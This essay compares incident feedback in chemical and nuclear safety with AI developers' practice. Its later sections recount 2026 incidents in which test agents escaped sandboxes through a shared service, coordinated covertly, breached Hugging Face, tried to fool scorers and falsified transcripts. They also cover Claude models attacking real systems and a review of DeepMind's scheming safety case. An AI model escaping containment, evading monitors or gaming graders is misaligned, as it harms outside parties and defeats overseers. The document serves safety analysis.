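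The NRC shows that publication can work where reporting is compulsory. US nuclear plants must report certain types of event to it within 60 days, and it publishes the reports with the name of the plant. Its staff search these same reports for precursors to core damage. Operators cannot simply stop filing them, because that would break the law and the NRC has inspectors at every plant. INPO's confidential network has operated alongside the public reports for decades, so publishing the facts of serious events evidently did not destroy the private exchange. However, the public reports cover only events above a legal threshold, and the people who write them know that anyone may read them, so they are unlikely to include an employee's doubts about the maintenance manager.

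The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) goes further and publishes why an accident happened. Congress created it to investigate serious chemical accidents but gave it no power to fine companies. Its reports on the Texas City refinery and the fertiliser explosion in West, Texas, name the companies and examine decisions by managers and regulators as well as the equipment. By law, nobody can use the Board's conclusions as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. A legislature can therefore reduce the fear of liability without keeping the findings secret, although a plaintiff's lawyer can still read the report and look for the same evidence elsewhere.

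The Board can investigate only a small share of accidents, and it usually arrives after somebody has been hurt or a plant has burned. A company could not have kept most of these events secret, so publishing them deters few reports. Publishing near misses might deter many, because often only one or two people know that anything happened. For near misses, the ASRS approach seems better, since it would protect the operator who noticed the silent alarm and still publish what happened to the tank.

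## How much of an incident can be used once its record is redacted?

How much a de-identified record helps engineers elsewhere depends on what the editor removes. The following record is invented.

> At 5.40 a.m. on 14 January 2023, Anna Reed, the night operator at Northmere Coatings' Eastwick works, smelled solvent. Hexane was running out of the vent of tank T-12, which a road tanker was filling. She stopped the pump. About 900 litres had collected inside the wall around the tank, but nothing ignited. The level gauge showed 76 per cent, and the high-level alarm, set at 90 per cent, had not sounded. Both instruments calculate the level from the pressure at the bottom of the tank, and both were still set for toluene, which the tank had held until the previous week. The form for approving the new solvent had questions about fire and seals but none about instruments. Northmere has 14 tanks of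 this design, which had run for 126 tank-years without an overflow. It corrected the settings and fitted a switch at the top of the tank that stops the pump when liquid touches it.

Hexane weighs about 0.66 kilograms per litre and toluene about 0.87. A gauge calibrated for toluene therefore shows a tank full of hexane as only 76 per cent full (0.66/0.87), so the alarm could never have sounded. On the drawings, the gauge and the alarm looked like two independent instruments.

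### Three stages of redaction

The editor first removes the names of the operator, the company and the site, along with the tank number and the date. She also removes the number of tanks and their years of service, because a competitor might recognise a company with 14 tanks.

At the second stage she takes out the equipment and process details, which leaves "A tank of flammable liquid overflowed during filling. After a change, the level gauge misread and the alarm did not sound." At the third stage only the general lesson remains, "Assess the effects of every change before making it."

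An engineer who wants to add the incident to her HAZOP worksheet could fill in these fields:

| Field | Names and site removed | Equipment and process details also removed | Only the general lesson left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part | Filling line of a solvent tank | Filling line of a tank | Empty |
| Deviation | More level | More level | Empty |
| Cause | Gauge has settings for a heavier solvent and reads too low | Gauge misreads after some change | "A change" |
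| Consequence | Tank overflows; about 900 litres of hexane escape and may ignite | Flammable liquid escapes | Empty |
| Safeguard | The alarm fails along with the gauge; a switch at the top of the tank would work | An alarm, which may fail | Empty |

The second version adds little to an ordinary worksheet, though it looks almost complete. Most HAZOP teams will already have thought of a faulty gauge. The editor has cut the detail they may have missed, which is that one wrong setting can disable both the gauge and the alarm at once.

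Real databases stop redacting at different stages. The Process Safety Incident Database (PSID) of the Center for Chemical Process Safety is close to the first stage. Vaughan and Kelly's *CCPS Process Safety Incident Database (PSID)* describes its original design, with 13 required fields and four optional ones. Companies had to describe the incident in full, but they could leave out the year and the state. Once the administrator had accepted an incident, staff destroyed every record of the company, its address and the date. The *PSID Tutorial* from the Center's parent organization, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers (AIChE), lists the contributing failures in safety management among the optional fields. Northmere could therefore have left out one such failure, the form that did not ask about instruments.

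The incident database of DECHEMA, a German chemical engineering society, is more heavily edited in some respects. Mitropetros and Gasche (2016) explain in *History Does Not Have to Repeat Itself* that an officer first erases the year, the company, the location and the sender's name. A group of experts then cuts everything readers do not need. They often replace the name of a substance with a hazard such as "toxic" or "flammable", so that readers do not focus only on the substance.

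There is a good reason to replace substance names with general terms, since an engineer who stores acetone might ignore a report about hexane. But replacing both "hexane" and "toluene" with "flammable liquid" would hide the difference that caused the overflow, while "a lighter flammable liquid" would keep it. DECHEMA's experts would probably notice this, because they reconstruct each incident before they shorten the text, but an editor who only crossed out trade secrets might miss it.

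### What an analyst can no longer work out

The tank incident applies to another plant only if that plant measures the tank level by pressure and the liquid in the tank can change. An engineer with radar gauges can set it aside and write down why. With only the second version, she would have to check everything that could make any instrument misread after any change, and would more likely do nothing. Wood and colleagues give a similar example of a report that attributes a leak to a failed pump seal. Readers cannot tell whether the plant had maintained the pump badly, operated it badly or chosen the wrong equipment.

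DECHEMA's officer keeps the sender's identity while the experts are working, in case they have questions, and then permanently erases it. After that, nobody can call the plant to ask whether the gauge and the alarm shared a setting, as a reader normally could. AIChE's *Participation in PSID* (2024) allows companies to make special arrangements to keep a record of who submitted an incident, so follow-up questions may still be possible.

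The first redaction also removed the number of tank-years, and the engineer cannot estimate a frequency without it. The editor could have kept a range, such as "100 to 200 tank-years", without revealing much.

A large database doesn't automatically solve this problem. According to AIChE, an industry-wide database covers at least ten times as much operation as the largest single company's records. But PSID originally required each company to submit between one and ten incidents a year, depending on its sales, so the number of incidents in the database partly reflects the quota. If a company has 40 incidents and submits the three most instructive, dividing three by its plant-years gives less than a tenth of the true rate. DECHEMA's database is even less suitable for counting, because the experts reject reports that add nothing new. Ten overflows with the same cause might appear as one.

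Redaction also makes it harder to recognise two reports of the same event. Suppose Northmere and the haulage company both report the overflow. In the full records, the date and site show that both reports describe the same event. After the first stage of redaction, the solvents and the 900 litres still show this. After the second, "a tank overflowed during filling" and "liquid escaped from a vent during a delivery" look like two incidents, and an analyst may think she has found a pattern.

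### Why there are so few estimates of coverage

To measure coverage, a researcher needs a system's hazard analysis and the incidents that happened in that system. De-identification deliberately removes the link between the two. AIChE's *Project Scope* reports that PSID contains over 710 incidents, but a researcher with access to all of them could not tell which company's HAZOP to compare with each one.

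That leaves mainly people inside the organisations. Hospital staff produced most of the published figures from their own departments' records. Chemical companies may have run such comparisons too, but a company with a poor result has little reason to publish it, and outsiders would not know about the comparison.

Other researchers also cannot repeat a published comparison without the incident records. To check whether the FMEA in the stereotactic radiotherapy study covered 20 of the 33 incidents, for example, they would need to read all 33 reports. Redacted reports would not be enough, because vague descriptions are too easy to match. The second version of the tank incident fits an ordinary HAZOP row about a faulty gauge, but the full record shows that the row misses the shared setting. Suppose judges reading the full records find that an analysis covers 15 of 30 incidents. If redaction makes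 six of the misses look like matches, measured coverage rises from 50 to 70 per cent although the analysis is no better.

Companies could publish the result of the comparison even if they keep the HAZOP secret. *Production and storage of fertilizers*, a bulletin from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, does this for an accident involving a buffer tank. Two evenings before the accident, a high-temperature alarm went off, and staff dismissed it without investigating. The next evening the temperature was still rather high, but they assumed the measurement was wrong because other readings looked normal. The bulletin adds that neither the HAZOP nor the risk analysis had linked any hazard to this tank. A reader can count that as a miss without seeing either document. If every published record included such a statement, outsiders could roughly estimate coverage, though they would have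 to trust each company to judge its own analysis honestly.

### Passing on the lesson without the record

The owner of a record can give it to a trusted body that answers questions about it, instead of editing it for publication. US airlines do something like this through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which the FAA funds. MITRE, a not-for-profit organisation that runs research centres for the federal government, facilitates the programme. Business Aviation Insider describes MITRE as a "trusted third party" for operators worried about privacy. ASIAS analysts can query millions of flight data records as well as de-identified written reports. A board of government and industry members authorises the studies, and participants receive the results.

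ASIAS started with four airlines in 2007. MITRE now counts 46, which carry out more than 99 per cent of US airline operations. MITRE's analysts combine the airlines' data with radar tracks and weather records, so they can recover some of the circumstances that a written report leaves out.

A similar body for chemical plants might tell the engineer that a gauge and an alarm had failed together three times in 20,000 tank-years, each time after a change of liquid. She would learn the conditions and frequency of the failure without hearing of Northmere. But she would have to trust the body to have searched properly, and the companies would have to trust it with their full records. If a board had to approve each study, as at ASIAS, the arrangement would also work better for questions about a whole industry than for those of a single designer.

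Summaries over many events give an analyst less detail but can reveal patterns that nobody would see in one record. For example, the NEA and IAEA's Blue Book describes a problem with old maintenance procedures. Experienced workers made up for small errors in them, but newer workers relied on the text as written. A HAZOP team could find this a useful prompt, but would still have to work out which procedure and which error could cause harm at its own plant. Readers also have to trust whoever chose and classified the events, because they cannot see the original records.

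A summary can be more useful to someone who controls the design. Stamicarbon, a company that licenses urea technology, recorded 20 major accidents at urea plants between 1967 and 1981, eight of them linked to hydrogen explosions. It responded by removing hydrogen from the carbon dioxide supply and adding air instead of pure oxygen. Fertilizer International's *Making fertilizer plants safe* (2020) reports that no plant with both measures has had a hydrogen explosion since. That is encouraging, but the evidence would be stronger if readers knew how many years those plants had run and how often plants without the measures had exploded over the same period.

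Some databases give different people different levels of access. One of these collects common-cause failures, in which several components fail for the same reason, as the gauge and alarm did at Northmere. NEA's *ICDE Project Report* explains that most countries have too few of these events to analyse using only their own data. Under the rules in NEA's *International Common-cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, participating organisations get access in proportion to what they contribute, and everyone else can read reports on the engineering lessons.

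PSID is stricter, since outsiders get nothing and AIChE excludes governments and regulators. An engineer at a participating company can read something close to the first version of the tank incident. Members have to trust the administrator and one another. Requiring contributions for access encourages companies to share, but a company designing its first plant has no incidents to contribute.

A shared register of scenarios lists what can go wrong in a type of plant and leaves out the incidents. Two industry websites opened public registers for ammonia and urea plants in 2017. By early 2018 the urea register contained 100 hazards connected with more than 100 incidents, which had killed at least 65 people. The compilers drew on incident databases, published HAZOP results and reports from members of the website. They suggest safeguards for each hazard.

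*A comprehensive review of hazards identification and risk assessment in ammonia plants* (Cojocaru and Pattabathula, 2023) includes part of a similar collection of more than 300 causes. Its entries come close to a HAZOP row. In one, a problem upstream sends gas of the wrong composition into the methanator. The reaction gives off too much heat, the vessel fails, and flammable gas escapes and may catch fire. The safeguard is a temperature monitor that trips the methanator. The entry has no separate field for the deviation, but an analyst can easily add "more temperature" to complete the row.

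Other entries are less helpful. For several heat exchangers, Cojocaru and Pattabathula give the causes of a leak as corrosion, overpressure, mechanical failure or a weld defect, which any HAZOP team would list. They also mix incidents that have happened with ones that might, so nobody can use the list to measure coverage or estimate a frequency. None of the ten scenarios they publish for carbon dioxide removal and methanation mentions the seal gas supply that contributed to the fertiliser plant's fire.

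Registers are better at correcting assumptions that a whole industry shares. According to Fertilizer International, the incidents in the urea register make it questionable whether two non-return valves of different designs are enough to stop corrosive liquid flowing back into a urea plant's feed pipes, though HAZOP teams generally accept that they are. A team can act on that warning without knowing which plants were involved. The register also supports the argument of practitioners who want HAZOPs to cover maintenance. Only 16 of the 100 hazards arose during maintenance, but they led to at least 20 deaths, compared with at least 28 for the 74 hazards in normal operation.

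Users have to trust the compilers' selection and interpretation of incidents. The compilers may also have a commercial interest, because the urea register refers readers to companies that can help with the safeguards. The same two websites developed the Fertilizer Industry Operational Risk Database (FIORDA), which exchanges data among participating companies. *Ammonia Process Safety Management*, the project page, reports 320 case studies and 740 preventive solutions. Holliman reports in *Yara has joined FIORDA as the Founder Member* that the fertiliser producer Yara became the founder member.

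For the Northmere incident, a register entry would probably be the best way to help other engineers find the hazard. The entry "Gauge and alarm both have settings for a heavier liquid, so the tank overflows" would give the whole cause and almost nothing that identifies the company. To estimate how often this happens, engineers would still need a trusted body that knew the number of tanks.

### Using a confidential incident as a blind test

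The owner of a confidential record could also use it to test other people's hazard analyses. This is a proposal, and somebody may already have tried it, since the evidence here does not include a search for organisations that do this. EPRI's pump test was similar, but Bruce Geddes later described the event in public. Under this proposal, the event would stay secret.

Northmere could give a HAZOP team the drawings of the tank, the list of instruments and the plan to switch to hexane, as they stood before the overflow. A judge at Northmere would then check the team's final worksheet for a row in which the new solvent makes both instruments read too low, and would tell the team only whether the worksheet contained such a row.

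If Northmere did not want to release its drawings, the team could submit a HAZOP of its own tanks instead. The judge would then have to check that the scenario was possible in those tanks, because a team with radar gauges should not lose marks for leaving it out. But if the judge asks what kind of gauges the tanks have, the team can guess that the incident involved gauges.

Even a plain yes or no reveals something about an incident, and repeated answers can reveal which worksheet row matches it. Suppose a worksheet has 1,000 rows and the judge confirms that one of them matches. The team could resubmit half of the rows, see whether the answer was still yes, and keep halving until it found the row, which would take only about ten more answers. The judge should therefore give a single score for a batch of incidents, such as seven out of twelve, and accept only one final version of the worksheet,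 because a team that could resubmit could delete one row and see whether the score fell. Even with these limits, a team with a perfect score would still learn that every incident in the batch is somewhere on its worksheet.

A more serious difficulty arises if the team has analysed its own tanks and missed the scenario, because Northmere then knows that another company's tank could overflow in the same way. Keeping quiet to preserve the test would be hard to defend. After scoring, Northmere should at least warn the team about the hazard, perhaps in the words of a register entry. But the team then knows the answer and may tell others, so each incident can be used for only a limited number of tests.

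The owner's choice of which incidents to release can also distort the score. Suppose a company has 40 incidents on record and an analysis covers 24 of them, or 60 per cent. If the company withholds the ten most embarrassing, eight of which the analysis missed, the analysis covers 22 of the remaining 30, or 73 per cent. This can happen even if the company isn't trying to cheat. PSID's original rules, for example, let members leave out incidents that might end in court, and those are unlikely to be a random sample.

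To prevent this, the company could give an outside body a complete list of its incidents before seeing the analysis, and that body could choose the test cases at random. The company could also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of each record, a short code calculated from the text and a secret random number. An auditor who later received the record and the number could check that nobody had rewritten the incident to fit the score. The code would not show whether the judge had been too generous, so a second judge, bound by a confidentiality agreement, would have to read the records and rescore the worksheets.

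## How do AI developers feed incidents back into their hazard analyses and safety cases?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line. OpenAI and a group of outside investigators published long reports in August, so readers can trace the incident from the first warnings to the changes in OpenAI's safety arguments. How useful those changes are depends partly on what analyses AI developers had to begin with.

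### What developers publish

AI developers usually start from threat models, which describe ways an AI model could contribute to serious harm. A threat model is much broader than a HAZOP row, and a single one might cover every way an AI model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rates its threat models in a regular Risk Report. The second report, published on 14 August 2026, covers four threat models, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended.

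The same report corrected a rating because a safeguard had not worked as the analysts assumed. Anthropic relies on classifiers, programs meant to block requests for help with biological weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the classifiers were off for these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it revised its past rating for known chemical and biological weapons, as ai.rud.is describes. The old rating was wrong even if nobody misused those chats, because the analysts had assumed that the classifiers covered all the traffic.

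OpenAI's published Frontier Governance Framework applies the company's assessment of catastrophic risks to models it has released. It covers models in internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from the model getting round oversight. A research prototype not intended for release, like the main model in the Hugging Face incident, could easily fall outside the framework.

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) still call the debate about such safety cases "nascent" and want to rethink its foundations. Habli also co-wrote the 2015 proposal for dynamic safety cases, so he is unlikely to oppose the method itself.

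### An outside review of DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind has published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerns scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

- To cause severe harm by scheming, a model needs both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
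- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.
- It therefore cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

DeepMind supported the first step with research literature and its own threat modelling, and the second with tests on simpler stand-in tasks.

Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week for three months on a DeepMind safety case. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise DeepMind for stating its argument so openly, but they had trouble working out what the case covered. DeepMind had not defined "severe harm", and "internal deployment" could mean a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The reviewers also couldn't tell whether the case had influenced the decision to release the model or was only research.

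DeepMind had not published the documents in which safety engineers normally identify hazards, estimate risks and derive safety requirements, and the reviewers did not know whether any existed. The reviewers brainstormed their own list of ways the model could cause harm. The lack of published documents is a serious obstacle to feedback, because without a hazard log or worksheet, outsiders cannot check after an incident whether the analysts had foreseen it.

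The reviewers then used past incidents from other industries to test the first step of the argument. DeepMind had claimed that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and inferred that a model would need exceptional stealth to do so. In two of the incidents, faulty software caused large losses although nobody had hidden anything. In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and one estimate put the losses in the UK alone at $2 billion or more. In 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital installed code that sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

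Only the CrowdStrike example is clearly a counterexample. The reviewers had defined severe harm as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties, and Knight Capital lost less than half of the $1 billion. DeepMind could also reply that a schemer would have to know in advance which change would get past the controls, whereas an accident can happen through bad luck alone. But one counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, and the search took the reviewers little effort.

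The reviewers also wanted to know how long the safety case would stay valid. Its argument relies on the model lacking certain abilities, including awareness of its own situation. That awareness makes a model more useful, so DeepMind has reason to develop it. The reviewers recommended that the case explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. An engineer who caught a model hiding a change from its overseers could then see which claim to reopen. DeepMind clarified its main claim before the review began and had the opportunity to comment on a draft.

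### The warnings before the break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that test whether a model can exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on sandboxes (isolated computing environments) to contain them. The agents had no direct access to the internet but could install software through a shared internal service.

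Agents had been getting round these limits for two months. The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives the dates:

- On 8 May, an agent in a training run had a task that it could not complete offline. It tried to reach the internet through the shared service and failed.
- On 12 and 13 May, agents began to leave notes for one another on the service.
- On 26 May, agents reached the internet through it. At about that time, a team at OpenAI saw both the notes and some forbidden internet access.
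- On 27 June, a security monitor raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run. The on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents' traffic had brought the service down, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. They rebuilt the service, closed the weaknesses they had found, and let the cyber tests resume on 7 July.

On 8 July the agents reached the internet again. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, helped by login credentials that its users had left exposed online. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

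Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasises these missed signals, and OpenAI accepts that some of them could have led to an earlier response. In a chemical plant they would have counted as near misses. People noticed several of them, but OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not understand that the agents had built a message board, or why it mattered. The repair on 5 and 6 July dealt with the faults that responders had found. If responders had also looked for the extent of cause, they would have asked why so much depended on one service that every agent could use. The RAF made a similar mistake when it replaced the Nimrods' hot-air ducts but left them running close to the fuel.

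### Which assumptions failed

Two staff members of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack. Together with OpenAI's report, it shows that at least four assumptions behind the tests were false.

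| Assumption | What happened | What OpenAI did about it |
|---|---|---|
| Agents without direct internet access cannot reach the internet | They reached it through the shared software service | Blocked indirect routes for high-risk work and put it behind two separate layers of network isolation |
| Agents in separate sandboxes work alone | They used the service as a message board | Removed the service from these environments; expanded training and tests on communication between agents |
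| The tasks can be solved as intended | No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks | Listed no check for unsolvable test tasks in its plan of action |
| Staff will stop a run that sets off an alarm | They let the run continue on 27 June | Expects staff to pause a run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false |

The third assumption deserves more attention than it gets in the plan. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the set but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other. Some of the 198 may be very hard rather than impossible, but METR found that the agents who started looking for ways to cheat were usually those given an impossible task.

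A HAZOP team might have questioned the second assumption by applying the guide word "as well as" to the flow of software from the service to the agents, which would have required it to ask what else could travel along the same path. In STPA terms, the advice on 27 June was a missing command, "stop the run", when agents were already outside their intended limits. Both rows are easy to write in hindsight, and only a blind test could show whether a team working from the April drawings would have written them.

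The two reports differ on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, while METR thinks they were mainly trying to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, they had found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR's explanation seems more convincing, because agents that can already produce an answer have little reason to steal it. The difference matters for the correction, because keeping answers off the internet would remove the reason OpenAI gives but would do much less to stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

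### What OpenAI changed in its analysis

Most of OpenAI's plan consists of changes to the system. The company isolated the agents better, extended its monitoring of the models' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes down as it works), revised its training to discourage unauthorised actions, and set rules for who may stop a run. OpenAI states that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what the monitoring had to catch when it expanded it.

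In September, an agent got through a gap in OpenAI's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot, and the company paused training of its most capable models, according to a *Wall Street Journal* account quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. So the first round of corrections had left at least one route open, although this time OpenAI stopped much more of its own work in response.

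OpenAI also revised its threat model, dropping the assumptions that a sophisticated cyberattack needs constant human direction and that attackers work through one step at a time. It built a test that measures how readily a model attacks infrastructure outside its task. In preliminary trials, the instructions and software that OpenAI uses in its commercial coding product cut such attacks to less than one per cent of the original rate. This suggests that the usual safeguards are effective, but also that a test without them needs much stronger containment.

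OpenAI had already used failures in this way on a smaller scale. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways the existing tests had not covered. The company withdrew access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It published this account on 20 July, the day it realised its agents might have attacked Hugging Face.

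In August the incident began to affect whether OpenAI trained models at all. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* linked it to the need for stronger safeguards at every stage of training. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it collected more evidence that its safeguards worked.

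OpenAI turned this into a general principle on 28 September. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a safety case, before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines in it cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

The move from release to training fits what happened in July, because a safety case written for release would not have covered a prototype that OpenAI never planned to release. The prototype had also learned some of its behaviour in training. OpenAI's researchers reviewed one of the training runs and found that the model had probed its surroundings increasingly often and had sometimes earned rewards by doing so. The guidelines also include incident investigations, which gives incidents a recognised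 place in the safety argument. DeepMind's reviewers had found this missing from DeepMind's safety case when they asked what would make it invalid.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts they can yet be as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. thezvi is unsure whether the guidelines would be enough, but thinks a company that fully carried them out would be far ahead of current practice.

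By 18 November, OpenAI listed safety cases among the processes it had introduced. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. The company now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out. It also says the incident taught it not to rely on sandboxing alone. This corrects the assumption that sandboxing is enough, so it could also prevent failures quite unlike the one in July. To know whether the company has applied this lesson consistently, an outsider would have to read a finished safety case and check which claims still depend on a single barrier.

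OpenAI then proposed a similar duty for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes a plan under which a developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever its models were about to pass a set level of capability. At the first level, the evidence would mainly concern whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI wants to define the levels partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between companies and do not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become considerably more capable without triggering a new review, unless the other tests in the proposal detected the change.

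### Anthropic's changes after its own incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records, as the IAEA wants nuclear operators to do when another plant has an incident. The search began two days after the disclosure, according to a letter to Anthropic from the office of US Rep. Casar. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained access to real systems without permission. Transcripts that the scan had missed contained a fourth. The company then searched 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but somebody had left the connection open by mistake.

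In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that blocks attempts to leave the sandbox, ends the task and alerts a person. It also put its riskier cyber tests under stronger isolation and paused some of its training environments for several weeks.

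It also asked its outside testers to start checking before every test that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision. They should confirm that each task can be solved, which would address the problem that OpenAI's plan leaves open. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", because a statement that the model has no access may turn out to be false.

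Anthropic made those changes to the system within about a month. It also changed its analysis, starting with the scope. Since April the company had been tightening its security and monitoring its internal coding agents, but it had paid too little attention to tests, especially those run by outsiders. OpenAI's monitoring had likewise concentrated on employees' use of coding agents. HAZOP teams make a similar omission when they study only normal operation.

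Anthropic then revised its explanation of the incidents. In July it had described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. In a later alignment assessment, it concluded that the models had played down strong evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. The company regrets inferring so much from what the models wrote. It still believes that a sealed environment would have prevented all four incidents. But if it had stopped at the July explanation, it could have sealed the environment without changing the models' behaviour.

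The revised explanation led to new tests before release. Anthropic now gives models cyber tasks that mix signs of simulation with signs of reality and have no permitted solution, which it had never done before. In a simulated version, Claude Mythos 5, the model behind the most worrying incident, was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. For the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the figure was about 30 per cent, and only after they had correctly stated that the environment was simulated, so it is hard to know how they would behave on a real network. The published risk ratings may take longer to reflect this, since the August Risk Report covers only the period to 15 July.

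### Why feedback is harder than in a process plant

AI companies replace their models within months, so a lesson about one model may not stay useful for as long as a lesson about a solvent tank, which may be in service for decades. OpenAI had to decide whether to release GPT-6.1 Astra less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, and cancelled it because tests showed more deception and more actions that users had not authorised. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that a full investigation of an incident could take weeks or months. By then the company may be selling a different model. Anthropic has studied its fourth incident in less depth, partly because it involved an early version of an older model with a substantially different mix of training tasks.

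A model can also behave differently when given the same input again. One of Anthropic's research models stopped its attack after it identified its target as real. When the researchers re-ran it from earlier points in the transcript, it usually continued the attack. Someone who read only the original transcript would have overestimated how likely the model was to stop.

This variation makes rare failures hard to find before they happen. If one run in 1,000 goes badly wrong, a tester who tries 100 runs has a 90 per cent chance of seeing no such failure. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests, and at that rate about 20 in every 20,000 runs would go wrong. A few were enough to matter in that incident, because the agents that found the message board could draw in others.

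The cause of a fault is harder to establish inside a model than in a stuck alarm, which a mechanic can take out and check for corrosion. Anthropic examined the training of its models back to the Claude 4 series and found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. This reasoning appeared in some training runs but did not become more common as training went on, which counts against the simple explanation that the training had rewarded it.

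Experiments can narrow down the possible causes. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments where it could earn rewards by cheating. In simulations, it then broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The same model before this training, and several public Claude models, did not misbehave to the same degree. This is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce such behaviour. It doesn't establish that rewarding cheating caused the summer's incidents, and Anthropic does not claim it was their only cause.

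Correcting a model can also make its next failure harder to detect. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, training may favour misbehaviour that the monitor misses. Designers of level alarms don't face this problem, because a tank can't learn to evade its alarm. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid encouraging such evasion.

### What logs and replays make possible

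Developers usually record what an AI agent did and the reasoning it wrote down, and they can often run it again from any point in the record. This gives AI investigators a great advantage over investigators of chemical plant accidents, who could not, for example, rerun the Moerdijk reactor from a minute before the explosion with a slower heating rate.

Anthropic tested its explanations by going back to a point in the Mythos 5 transcript, editing the evidence the model saw and letting it continue. Clearer hints that the systems were real made the model mention possible harm more often, but it stopped attacking only when the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company, and it attacked considerably less often when given hints that nobody had authorised the attack. The two incidents therefore call for different corrections, although they looked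 alike from outside.

Replays can also show how well a safeguard would have worked. Anthropic found that its new live monitors would have caught the behaviour reliably. A separate monitor, which reads the chain of thought afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated as true. Replays can also be run in large numbers. After a correction, about 3,000 runs without a failure would give 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate in those conditions was below one in 1,000.

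However, the records are neither complete nor wholly reliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI maintains that none of the attempts at falsification it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. Both could be right if they mean different copies of the record, but an investigator needs to know which copy she has. METR's investigators also had about 1,300 very long transcripts, far too much for people to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

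### Methods for investigating agents and updating the case

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods for investigating human error to AI and describes three types of cause. System factors come from how developers built and trained the agent, contextual factors from its task, tools and information, and cognitive errors from how it interpreted its situation and chose what to do. In the Hugging Face incident, the rewards for probing would be a system factor, the unsolvable tasks and the shared service would be contextual factors, and the agents' false belief about the scorer would be a cognitive error. Each suggests a different correction, so an investigator who stops at the first plausible cause will probably miss some corrections.

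Ezell and colleagues also list the information that investigators need: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and details of its tools. They wrote before the incidents of 2026, and investigators have since tried much of this. METR had the logs and could run experiments at OpenAI. Its assignment did not include the earlier incidents in training or OpenAI's planned corrections, so it could not judge whether those corrections would address the cause.

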